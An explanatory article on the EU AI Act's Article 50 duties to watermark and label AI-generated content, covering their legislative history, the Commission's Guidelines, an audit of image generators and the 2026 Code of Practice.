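# Mandatory Marking and Labelling of AI-Generated Content in the European Union: Trust, Tracking and Evasion

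## Why the EU requires AI-generated content to be marked

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their AI systems generate. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The same article requires professional users of AI to tell the public when they publish certain AI-written texts or a deepfake. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. China and India have also legislated to make synthetic media easier to detect, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026).

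### Hidden marks and visible labels

Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to make a clip of a mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe, and the clip spreads through a messaging app. The company behind the generator may have altered the pixels in a pattern that viewers can't see but a detector (a tool that looks for that company's pattern) can find. Adding such a signal is called marking. Labelling means giving viewers a notice they can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the picture. Viewers can read this label without a tool, but anyone who forwards the clip can easily crop it out first.

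The Act makes providers responsible for marking and deployers responsible for labelling. A provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority for something other than personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes the mayor clip as a private joke is not a deployer. Neither is a platform that only passes the clip on, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of Article 50. Nobody has to label the clip, so the hidden mark is the only signal the law requires in it, and that mark helps viewers only if a person or an app checks for it.

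Marks come in roughly three kinds, which Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe for images:

- A watermark is a signal that the content itself carries, such as a statistical tilt in the choice of words or pixels. Finding it takes a detector built for that particular watermark.
- Signed metadata is a note attached to the file about where the content came from, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering; notes under the main open standard, C2PA, go by the name Content Credentials. Anyone can check the signature, but social media platforms often strip the note when a user uploads the file.
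- With fingerprinting or logging, the provider leaves the content alone and stores a digest or a copy of each output. Someone who later finds a suspicious item can then ask whether it matches anything in the store.

Watermarks also differ in how much information they carry. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) distinguishes zero-bit watermarks, which show only that a mark is present, from multi-bit watermarks, which also hold a message, such as the provider's name or the time of generation. In principle, the message could be an account number. Article 50 does not require this. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an independent expert study for the Commission, places longer messages outside the article's scope because the article concerns only whether content is artificial.

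### From deepfake disclosure to a marking duty

The Commission's original proposal, of 21 April 2021, contained no marking duty. Its Article 52(3) required the "users" of an AI system (the Act now calls them deployers) to disclose that a deepfake was artificial. Thierry Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told the European Parliament that there were exceptions for law enforcement and for free expression and the arts. The Commission regarded deepfakes as a limited risk. Angelica Fernandez, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, listed enforcement of the new disclosure duty among the concerns about the proposal. Enforcement is difficult because the duty fell on the person who published the fake, and a person who means to deceive has a strong reason not to disclose it.

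The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022 and left this rule almost untouched. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have extended disclosure to text and required the label on a deepfake to include, "whenever possible", the name of the person or company that made it. The negotiators' draft left out the naming requirement. A table in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 1 December, shows each institution's wording alongside that draft.

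Souverain traces the idea of marking language models' text at the source to a 2023 opinion of the French digital ethics committee and then to a G7 meeting in Japan. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* argues that developers should have to supply a public detection tool as a condition of releasing a model, and that this is technically feasible.

By 17 October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, was proposing a similar requirement. In a note, it suggested that providers should have to ensure that output "is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It wanted technology-neutral wording because there were not yet any consolidated technical solutions for machine-generated text. The negotiators knew this when they took up the duty for text. GESAC, which represents authors' societies, backed the proposal.

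According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November asking for a code of conduct instead of binding rules for companies that build foundation models, the large models on which many applications run. They objected to the whole regime for such models, not to marking in particular. The presidency still put forward a binding article in a further Council of the European Union note of 28 November. The draft required output to be "marked in a machine-readable format" by means that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023, according to Radel-Cormann's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (2024).

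The November draft put the marking duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, whereas Article 50(2) of the final law puts it on providers of AI systems, meaning the finished app or website. Many apps run on models from a few companies, so the change moved the legal burden towards smaller firms.

The lawmakers give their reasons in recitals 132 to 136. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles in an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to Recital 132, systems that talk to people or generate content can pose risks of impersonation or deception whether or not they count as high-risk. Recital 133 justifies marking on the grounds that synthetic content is becoming harder to distinguish from authentic content, that this affects "integrity and trust in the information ecosystem", and that new ways are needed "to trace origin of information".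 Acceptable techniques include watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of provenance, logging and fingerprints, alone or in combination. Recital 134 adds visible labels for deepfakes and for some texts on matters of public interest. Recital 135 allows for codes of practice, and the Commission published one in June 2026. Recital 136 links these measures to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation in elections. Marks are supposed to make this easier.

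### The argument for a mandate

Neither the recitals nor the negotiating papers set out the case for a compulsory rule step by step. Pieced together from them and from researchers who see a role for regulation, it goes like this:

- People increasingly cannot tell synthetic content from real content.
- Detectors that work without a mark are too unreliable to make up for this.
- Marking at the source would help, but a company that marks alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't.
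- So every provider should have a duty to mark, on common terms.

The claim about people's eyes and ears is plausible, and it becomes more so with each generation of models. But Recital 133 asserts it without any measurement, and it surely holds to different degrees for a short text, a photograph and a long video. There is also a gap between being unable to tell and being harmed. Anda Bologa, in *AI’s Rubberstamp*, an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, sees good reason to mark a fake recording of a politician or a cloned voice that authorises a bank transfer, because such things mislead by making people believe that an event took place. Text is murkier. People dictate, translate, prompt and rewrite, often with several tools, and a watermark can't distinguish a student who had an essay written from one who asked for better English. Nor does the absence of a mark make anything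 true, since people deceived one another perfectly well before AI. (Whether labels in fact change what readers believe is a matter for experiments.)

The best-known failure among detectors that don't rely on marks is a classifier OpenAI released in January 2023, which guessed from the text alone whether an AI had written it. OpenAI reported that on a set of difficult English texts, the tool caught 26% of the AI-written ones (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones (its false-positive rate). If an AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a classifier with those rates would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones, so about three in four flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July, citing its low accuracy.

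One tool from 2023 is not enough evidence to judge mark-free detection in 2026. Puccetti writes that older methods of attributing text to an author "consistently demonstrated shortcomings" on AI output, but the work cited for this dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Puccetti still recommends mark-free detection as a possible complement to watermarks and metadata. A more principled reason to prefer marks is that a watermark detector looks for a pattern the provider planted, so the provider can calculate how often unmarked text would match by chance and set the threshold accordingly. A mark-free detector has to infer origin from style, which keeps changing in both human and machine writing. However, it is the only option for content from a model that never applied a mark.

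Marks also have serious weaknesses, which are often left out of the argument for marking. The European Parliament's briefing *Generative AI and watermarking*, from around the time of the political agreement, warned of strong limitations in accuracy and robustness. In a study summarised in the Mozilla Foundation's *Watermarking, Content Labeling Struggle to Effectively Distinguish AI-Generated Content*, researchers rated seven methods of marking and labelling and gave none a "Good". In separate work on text, Puccetti and Souverain both conclude that no single method yet meets all of the Act's tests. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that checking for a mark is more reliable than guessing when a provider has applied one and nobody has tampered with it.

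### Do companies lose customers by marking?

In *AI Watermarking*, a study of US and EU policy documents, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) suggest that disclosure is unlikely to suit providers' business interests, because providers may expect it to discourage use of their tools. They cite OpenAI, which reportedly held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 partly because usage might drop. This is one company's reported concern about marking text, and it is weak evidence of how many customers would leave.

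There is better evidence on what companies did when no law compelled them to mark content. For *Missing the Mark*, published in *Policy & Internet* in 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University audited 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before the duty applied. They found most of the systems through Google Search and Apple's App Store and took the rest from Hugging Face, a site where developers share and run models. They generated at least two images with each system, using a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and one that openly asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused, they asked instead for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then read each system's documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata, ran the detectors they could obtain and looked for visible notices.

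| Kind of system | Checked | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model, reached over an interface | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Others' models under the app's own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

The 38% is generous in one respect. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, and 12 of the 19 used metadata, which a user can easily remove. It may be too low in another, since Rijsbosch and colleagues could test for only two families of invisible watermark and would have missed any that a company kept secret. Some downloads may also have lost their metadata on the way. And the audit covers images only. (It was never a test of compliance, as there was nothing yet to comply with.)

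The results for visible labels fit the idea that marking drives customers away rather well. Only two of the ten companies with their own models put a notice on the picture. In five of the nine systems that did label, users could remove the label with a checkbox or by moving to a paid plan, so some firms evidently expect people to pay for a clean image. The idea fits hidden marks badly, since eight of the ten companies already used them without any EU duty to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that these firms had their own reasons, such as keeping AI images out of their training data or off the social networks and search engines that many of them run. Hidden marks probably drive few customers away, at least for images, because customers don't see them.

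Marking was mostly missing further down the supply chain. Of the 40 systems in the other three groups, 11 had a mark. Several ran on models whose developers apply watermarks in their own products, but the watermark did not carry over to the app. On this evidence, that is a stronger reason for a mandate than the fear of losing customers. The G7 had already asked companies to develop watermarks and similar mechanisms voluntarily. Such requests can work on a few large firms with reputations to protect, but they are much less likely to persuade a little-known app developer who has never thought about marking.

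A common rule also helps providers coordinate. Puccetti finds that no marking method can be interoperable, meaning checkable in the same way for every provider, unless providers agree with one another and with the authorities. Even if every company willingly marked its output, but each in its own way, someone checking the mayor clip would have to try one detector after another.

But the firms that voluntary pledges miss are also the hardest for a European regulator to reach. Excluding the Hugging Face systems, roughly nine in ten providers in the audit were based outside the EU. The Act covers them if they offer their systems in the EU, but it is harder to enforce against a small app company on another continent. Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer developers to build in robust marks when they create a model, since few organisations can build advanced image models and each one's choice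 affects many apps. Their proposal is closer to the November 2023 draft than to the adopted rule, which places the duty on app providers, though Recital 133 allows for marking at the model level to help those providers. They also worry that visible labels on everything would push users towards platforms that ignore the law, so providers who comply would again risk losing customers to those who don't. Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, are more sceptical and doubt that watermarking is even feasible or effective for some types of media.

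Opponents also object that a system for tracing content to a machine could identify the person who requested it if the mark carried a longer message or the provider kept a log. They add that anyone determined to deceive people can remove the mark, forge it or use a model that never applies one, so it is mostly honest people's work that ends up marked.

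## What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The duty to mark is in the second paragraph of Article 50, and the duty to label is in the fourth. The article's other duties cover chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features. The marking and labelling paragraphs are short and leave important words such as "robust" and "reliable" undefined, so most of the working detail comes from the Commission's Guidelines. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the Guidelines on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties began, but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted. The page was last updated on 5 November 2026,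 offers 23 language versions and lists no substantive changes since July.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means, so a company that follows the Guidelines exactly could in principle still lose in court.

### Who has to mark, and what

A provider can be a company, a public authority or an individual, anywhere in the world, even if it gives its system away. According to the European Commission, a firm is also a provider if it builds a chatbot purely for its own use in the EU, or if it retrains another company's system and puts it into service under its own brand. A provider that offers nothing in the EU still comes under the Act if people there use its system's output, unless they do so only incidentally or without its permission.

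Article 2(12), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems under free and open-source licences from much of the Act, but not from Article 50. The maker of an open-source image app therefore has to mark its output like anyone else. But the duty applies to systems, so a developer who publishes only a component, such as a trained model with no app around it, does not have to mark. The European Commission only encourages such developers to build marks in. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it at home can probably make unmarked images without anyone breaking Article 50. The gap is sizeable, since the Maastricht audit found few marks on Hugging Face.

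The duty covers text, images, audio and video (including virtual reality). It can also apply to partly synthetic content. If someone uses AI to insert a person into a real photograph in a way that changes its meaning, the provider must mark the result. A video with sound needs a mark in both the picture and the soundtrack. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) writes an email to a customer, its provider must mark the email, but not the agent's intermediate reasoning or web requests.

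### Marks that people can check

Article 50(2) requires providers both to mark AI-generated output and to make it detectable, and the European Commission says that doing one without the other is not enough. A company that watermarks every image but keeps the detector to itself does not comply. People who come across the content must have access to a means of detection that gives them a result they can read.

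Where the industry has a public detection standard, providers must rely on it, ideally in a form that runs on the user's own device. Where no such standard exists, which the Commission expects to be the case for watermarks at first, a provider may offer its own detector or share one with others, as long as it works with the detectors that other providers use. The Commission wants this arrangement to last only until a common standard emerges, but making detectors work together before then is demanding.

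Article 50(5) also requires that the information reach people clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. Hidden marks fit this rule awkwardly because viewers can't see a pattern embedded in the pixels. The European Commission avoids this problem by interpreting "first exposure", for marks, as the moment when a person who wants to check the content opens the detector. Under this interpretation, hidden marks are lawful on their own, even though they inform only people who think to check.

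The provider can add the mark inside the model, while the system generates the content or afterwards. It can also rely on the model supplier's mark or on an outside service, but it must still show that the result complies. This should help small app companies, provided that their suppliers' marks carry over into the apps' output.

The solution as a whole has to pass four tests, which the European Commission defines roughly as follows:

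- Effective: the provider can detect its own marks, and people can use them to tell its system's output from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate under normal conditions, across the variety of content that the system produces.
- Robust: detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: different providers' solutions work together, so that people can detect AI content whichever marking technique a provider chose.

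Suppose a detector recognises 99 of every 100 marked images straight from the generator, but only 30 of every 100 after someone has taken a screenshot. It does well on reliability and badly on robustness. It is harder to say whether it fails the legal test, because these definitions set no maximum false-positive rate, no list of alterations that a mark must survive and no strength of attack. Such limits matter in practice because a platform using a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million genuine photographs it checked.

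All four tests apply only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of the type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a start-up can't call a method infeasible for lack of staff if it works with current technology. Cost can still count, mainly where a method would be expensive and would do little to help people recognise AI content. The state of the art means what the field accepts as good practice, so a provider need not adopt a watermark that is still experimental. Providers have to keep up as good practice changes, and a solution that passes in 2026 may fail a few years later even if the law stays the same.

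### What needs no mark

Article 50(2) itself has three exceptions. One is for AI that assists with standard editing, and another is for AI that does not substantially alter the material the user supplied. In both cases the European Commission asks much the same thing, namely whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent, and it gives a long list of examples, including these:

| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
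|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, light polishing, translating, transcribing a conversation | Summarising; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Removing red-eye, minor cropping, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white picture | Replacing a face, changing someone's skin colour, removing a person so that the meaning changes |
| Audio and video | Reducing noise, limited stabilisation, small changes of playback speed | Imitating a specific person's voice, showing realistic events that never happened |

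The exceptions are fairly easy to apply to red-eye removal and much harder to apply to prose. An ordinary request to make a letter sound better can cross from light polishing into rewriting. Because the exceptions depend on what the system does to the material each time, a provider may have to mark one of a chatbot's answers but not the next. The provider can try to sort the requests, or it can mark everything. Marking everything looks legally safer, because the exceptions remove the duty to mark but don't forbid marking. But then a detector could attribute a letter to AI even though its author wrote it unaided and asked only for a spelling check.

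The third exception covers systems that a law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The law must state the purposes and include safeguards for other people's rights, but it doesn't have to name the system. Public authorities other than the police can use the exception too. If an authority also uses the system for something else, such as ordinary public information, the duty applies to that use.

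The European Commission derives further exclusions from the purpose of the rule, which is to protect people from deception. Source code and its comments need no mark, nor does anything that one machine sends to another without a person seeing it. In film, game or advertising production, the provider has to mark only the final output. Very short outputs, such as single words, image captions and interface labels, are also exempt. This is sensible for a button in an app but harder to justify for captions, since a false caption under a genuine photograph can mislead people.

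Systems for internal industrial use are excluded from the marking requirement only if they meet all of the following conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design, and intended to be seen only by a limited, pre-defined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations. It must not be intended for use outside the company, and the company must have safeguards against leaks.

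Some products face lighter marking requirements. A car's navigation system may rely on metadata alone if its output is mainly instructive and technical measures keep that output inside the product. A provider may leave the mark off a virtual world that is generated in real time and not recorded, if marking is not technically feasible and users know the world is AI-generated. The Act does not cover systems that serve only scientific research, or their outputs.

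The exemption for personal use covers only deployers. If a family makes a Christmas card with deepfakes of its members, the family does not have to label the card, but the provider must still mark the images. Individuals do not qualify for the exemption if they are acting professionally, which for the European Commission includes anyone who regularly earns money from an activity or uses the system on behalf of a business.

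### When people must see a label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Commission breaks the Act's definition of a deepfake into four conditions, all of which must be met: (1) the content appreciably resembles something; (2) that thing exists; (3) it is a person, object, place, entity or event; and (4) the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone.

The word "existing" is the most open to dispute. Read plainly, it covers a fake video of a real doctor but not one of a doctor who never existed. The European Commission reads it much more broadly, to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. This reading leaves out physically absurd content, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese. The Commission argues that realistic inventions can also be a major source of deception, and an invented witness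 to a crime can indeed fool people about as well as a fake of a real one. However, its reading comes close to replacing "existing" with "realistic", and a company facing a fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

Whether content falsely appears authentic depends on its context and on the people likely to see it. The deployer does not have to intend any deception, so a company that makes a realistic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate the staff has made a deepfake. If the audience is likely to include children or elderly people, content can be a deepfake even if only they would take it for real. Film viewers don't expect the prairie behind an actor to be authentic, so an AI-generated background does not usually turn a film into a deepfake, but a fully AI-generated actor probably does.

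People must be able to see or hear the label without using a tool or taking any special step, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. A visible notice can supplement the provider's machine-readable mark but can't replace it, because software must be able to read the mark without human help. Under Article 50(5), the label must be clear, separate from its surroundings and present from the first exposure, and it must meet any accessibility rules that apply. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough. If people are likely to join a video partway through, the deployer should repeat the notice later where possible.

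A deployer must still disclose a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission's examples are a film with a digitally younger actor and an image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. "Evidently" is a strict condition, so the ordinary duty applies if the audience could be unsure what it is looking at. A work that both entertains and informs is treated as informative. Realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on social media do not qualify for the lighter rule. People shown in a work keep their rights over their data, image and voice even if the work is called art.

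The rule for text is narrower and covers only text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission takes such matters to include politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and much else that merits public debate. The rule does not cover a fantasy novel. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because nobody has published it.

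Even then, a deployer can leave out the label if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's minimum conditions, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including by checking facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system is not enough. The publisher must make it easy to find the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

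A newspaper may therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has checked it properly, so the absence of a label is no evidence that a human wrote the text. The label marks AI text that nobody has adequately reviewed or taken responsibility for, which is arguably more useful to a reader than knowing which software produced the first draft. The exemption does not cover deepfakes, which need a label even if an editor has approved them.

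The marking and labelling duties don't always cover the same content. The Commission exempts AI translations of text from marking, but its examples of articles that qualify for the editorial exemption include a human-reviewed translation. This suggests that an unreviewed AI translation of a political article would need a visible label even though the provider didn't have to put a hidden mark in it.

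### A campaign video and an article

Suppose a campaign consultant with her own small firm wants to attack a rival candidate's plan to close a hospital. She uses one company's video generator to make a realistic clip of the candidate defending the plan in front of a crowd, and another company's chatbot to write an article about the plan. She puts both on the campaign's public website and posts the clip on a large social media platform.

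The video company must mark the picture and the sound, and the chatbot company must mark the article. Both must give people a way to detect the marks. These duties apply whoever the customer is and whatever she plans to do with the content. If the video company runs its app on another firm's model, it can use that firm's watermark, but it is still responsible if the mark is missing.

The consultant is a deployer because she works professionally and decides how to use the tools. The party that hired her is not a deployer if it only ordered the material and left the use of AI to her. The European Commission says the same of a company that commissions an advertising agency. But if she works as a freelancer on the party's behalf and under its responsibility and control, the party is the deployer.

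Her clip is almost exactly one of the Commission's examples of a deepfake. It would be a deepfake even if every word came from the published plan, because the Act's definition covers content that falsely appears authentic *or* truthful, and this speech never took place. So she needs a visible or audible notice from the start, and probably again later, since people scrolling through a feed may miss the opening. If the platform has a labelling tool that produces a clear notice, she can use it for the clip she posts there. The ordinary rule applies even if she calls the clip satire, because a sober, realistic speech is not evidently satirical and the clip claims to inform voters about a hospital.

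The article is about politics and anyone can read it, so by default it needs a label too. She can avoid the label by checking the article's claims against the actual plan, taking responsibility for the article and publishing her contact details. The campaign's website would then lawfully show a labelled video beside an unlabelled article, though both are AI-generated. If she later asked the chatbot to restructure the article and posted the new version unread, she would need to label it. If the article reported the fake speech as a real event, she would have trouble claiming the exemption, because a proper fact-check would have caught the error.

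Article 50 imposes no duty on a voter who then crops out the notice and forwards the clip to relatives. The hidden mark is the only sign left to the relatives that the clip is AI-generated.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The platform in this example has no duty under Article 50, because it carried the consultant's post without deciding how she used the AI system. Article 2(5) of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also leaves unchanged the Digital Services Act's rules on the liability of online intermediaries. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but cannot require this under Article 50. A platform that strips the metadata from the consultant's clip does not breach the article, although it may remove the marking that the article required someone else to add.

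The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the possible measures. This provision is broader than Article 50(4) of the AI Act because it covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary photo-editing software. It is also weaker, because labelling is only one of several options for reducing risk and platforms don't have to label every deepfake. Platforms that look for hidden marks can use them to add labels on their own initiative.

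A platform that offers its own image generator, rather than only hosting content, is a provider and must mark the output. It is a deployer if it uses AI to make pictures for its own advertising. When a user reports an image as illegal, the platform must judge it under the relevant law, whether or not the image has a label.

### Dates, authorities and fines

The start date of 2 August 2026 applied even to systems that were already on the market. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of existing generative systems four more months, until 2 December 2026, to introduce marking without disrupting the market. This grace period did not cover systems that came onto the market from 2 August onwards, and it gave deployers no extra time. In October, the consultant could therefore have used an older generator that lawfully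 produced unmarked video, but she would still have had to label the clip herself.

Nobody has to retroactively mark or label output generated before 2 August, but the duty to label text depends on publication. If a deployer generated an article on a matter of public interest in July and published it in September, the article needs a label unless the editorial exemption applies.

Several authorities enforce Article 50. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, supervise most providers and deployers. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI systems that are built into very large platforms or search engines, or that qualify as such themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. In the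 campaign example, the AI Office would probably deal with the chatbot company if the company runs its own general-purpose model, and a national authority would deal with the consultant. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a consultant whose firm turns over €200,000 up to €6,000. For EU institutions the limit is €750,000. Fines are supposed to be dissuasive as well as proportionate, but €6,000 might not dissuade a well-funded campaign from using a small contractor to publish an unlabelled deepfake in the week before a vote. Other laws, such as those on data protection and personality rights, may add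 to the cost.

### Can a provider know whether it complies?

In March 2026, before the Commission had completed the Guidelines and the Code of Practice, *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) argued that providers had no clear way to comply. Article 50(2) names four qualities without defining any of them operationally. It refers to technical standards, but those available at the time dealt with related subjects. ISO 42001 covers how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 24028 covers the trustworthiness of systems and ISO/IEC 24027 covers bias. None specifies how to design, embed or verify a mark on a given type of output, or how to keep it intact when someone edits or converts the file. The paper also objected that the feasibility limit leaves open who decides what is feasible, by what standard and when.

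Schmitt and colleagues tested the rule on two kinds of system. The first generates synthetic data for training other AI models. If many of the training images carry a watermark, a model may learn to treat it as a meaningful feature of the pictures. A developer could keep a clean version for training and a marked one for people, but would then have to manage two datasets. The second kind checks facts by drawing on several sources and proposing a verdict, which journalists then revise. After a few rounds of revision, nobody can cleanly separate the human contribution from the machine's. They add that fact-checking systems can't use the exception for standard editing, because deciding whether a claim is true goes well beyond editing.

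Some of these difficulties depend on reading Article 50(2) as requiring a mark that humans can understand as well as one that machines can read. The European Commission has since limited the marking duty to machine-readable marks, so a provider does not have to put visible watermarks on training images. Data that passes only between machines is exempt, though this would probably not help a company that sells image collections for people to inspect. The Commission also says that providers need not record a full history of the content and that mixed human and AI content counts as synthetic. The provider of a fact-checking system therefore doesn't have to show who wrote which sentence. It still needs a mark that survives the journalists' edits, and the Guidelines address that problem only by limiting the duty in general to what is feasible.

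The complaint about standards has held up better. The European Commission now defines the four tests in words, but an engineer could not use those definitions to measure a watermark and declare it compliant. For demonstrating compliance, the Commission points to the Code of Practice, which it calls the only practical framework recognised across the EU. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have formally assessed the Code as adequate for this purpose. Authorities will focus on whether companies that sign the Code have followed its measures, and may take those measures into account to reduce a fine.

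The Code gives providers much of the guidance they need, but following it offers limited legal protection. The Commission describes adherence as a "legally certain" way of demonstrating compliance. Yet the European Union's Digital Omnibus states that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity, which would require an authority to treat a signatory as compliant until proven otherwise. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, likewise ranks the Code below the Act and notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission still expects harmonised standards to come later.

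Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show in other ways that it complies. But the European Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code's, so they will probably have to study the Code anyway. The Commission also warns that they may receive more requests for information.

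## The Code of Practice: how companies are to mark and detect

The AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the Code of Practice, and the final version came out on 10 June 2026, after drafts in December and March. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) has one section for providers and another for deployers. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Much of the argument over the drafts was about which measures should be optional.

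### Two marks for most content, one for plain text

No single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, so providers must put at least two marks in images, audio, video and "containerised" text (text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document). One mark is signed metadata and the other is an imperceptible watermark, which should remain if the metadata is lost.

The metadata has to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The provider signs this record digitally and adds the time, if the system knows it. The provider must keep its signing keys secret, unless the system runs somewhere that makes this impossible, such as on the user's device. The Code encourages providers to add the names of the system and the company, but doesn't require it.

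Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so for "free-form" text a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. A token is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. According to the Code, this is the shortest length at which current techniques work with "at least a basic level of reliability", and it is expected to fall as methods improve. For now, most social media posts, product reviews and text messages fall below the threshold. Someone could flood a forum with thousands of 100-word comments from a chatbot whose provider fully complies with the Code, and none of them would carry a watermark.

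The two kinds of text also overlap. The Code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of containerised text and website text as an example of free-form text, although a web page is normally both.

A provider can use a single technique for everything if it proves to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the Act and the Code require. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the provider may rely on its own documented tests. The March draft had a similar clause, and Google responded by asking, "At least the same as what?" The final version still doesn't say what the technique must be compared with, so a company with one very good watermark can't easily know in advance what it would have to show.

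Signatories also have duties towards marks that content already carries. If a user uploads a picture with signed metadata to an AI editor, the editor's provider must keep that metadata as far as it can, though it may update the record to keep it accurate. Its terms of use must forbid users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata. Open-source developers only have to mention this as good practice in their documentation. No signatory may offer or advertise a tool whose purpose is to get around marks. The duty to preserve marks covers metadata only, so a provider does not breach it if its editor destroys another company's watermark while repainting a picture.

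### Who can use the detectors

A signatory must offer a means of detecting every kind of mark it uses. This can be an online service, a program to download or a public specification from which others can build a detector. Detection is free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge people who send very large numbers of requests. Even then, it can't charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups.

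The online services must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. On request, they must supply a signed record of the result, with the time and a digest of the file, which would let a newspaper prove later what the detector had reported. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises old marks, and a provider that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities. The final version of the code requires only that people in the EU have access to the detection tools. The March draft required providers to host the tools in the EU or let people run them locally, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives this as the requirement.

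The general public must be able to use the detector for any content it may come across. This agrees with the Commission's Guidelines, which call for a means of detection open to the people exposed to the content. But Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in free-form text. Providers may reserve those detectors for verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. They reason that text watermarks can be less reliable and robust, so their detectors may produce misleading or low-confidence results. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods become the state of the art.

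The exception removes nearly all of the rule's benefit for ordinary readers. The watermark is the only mark that free-form text must carry, so a tenant who suspects that a chatbot wrote her landlord's letter may have no way to check for it.

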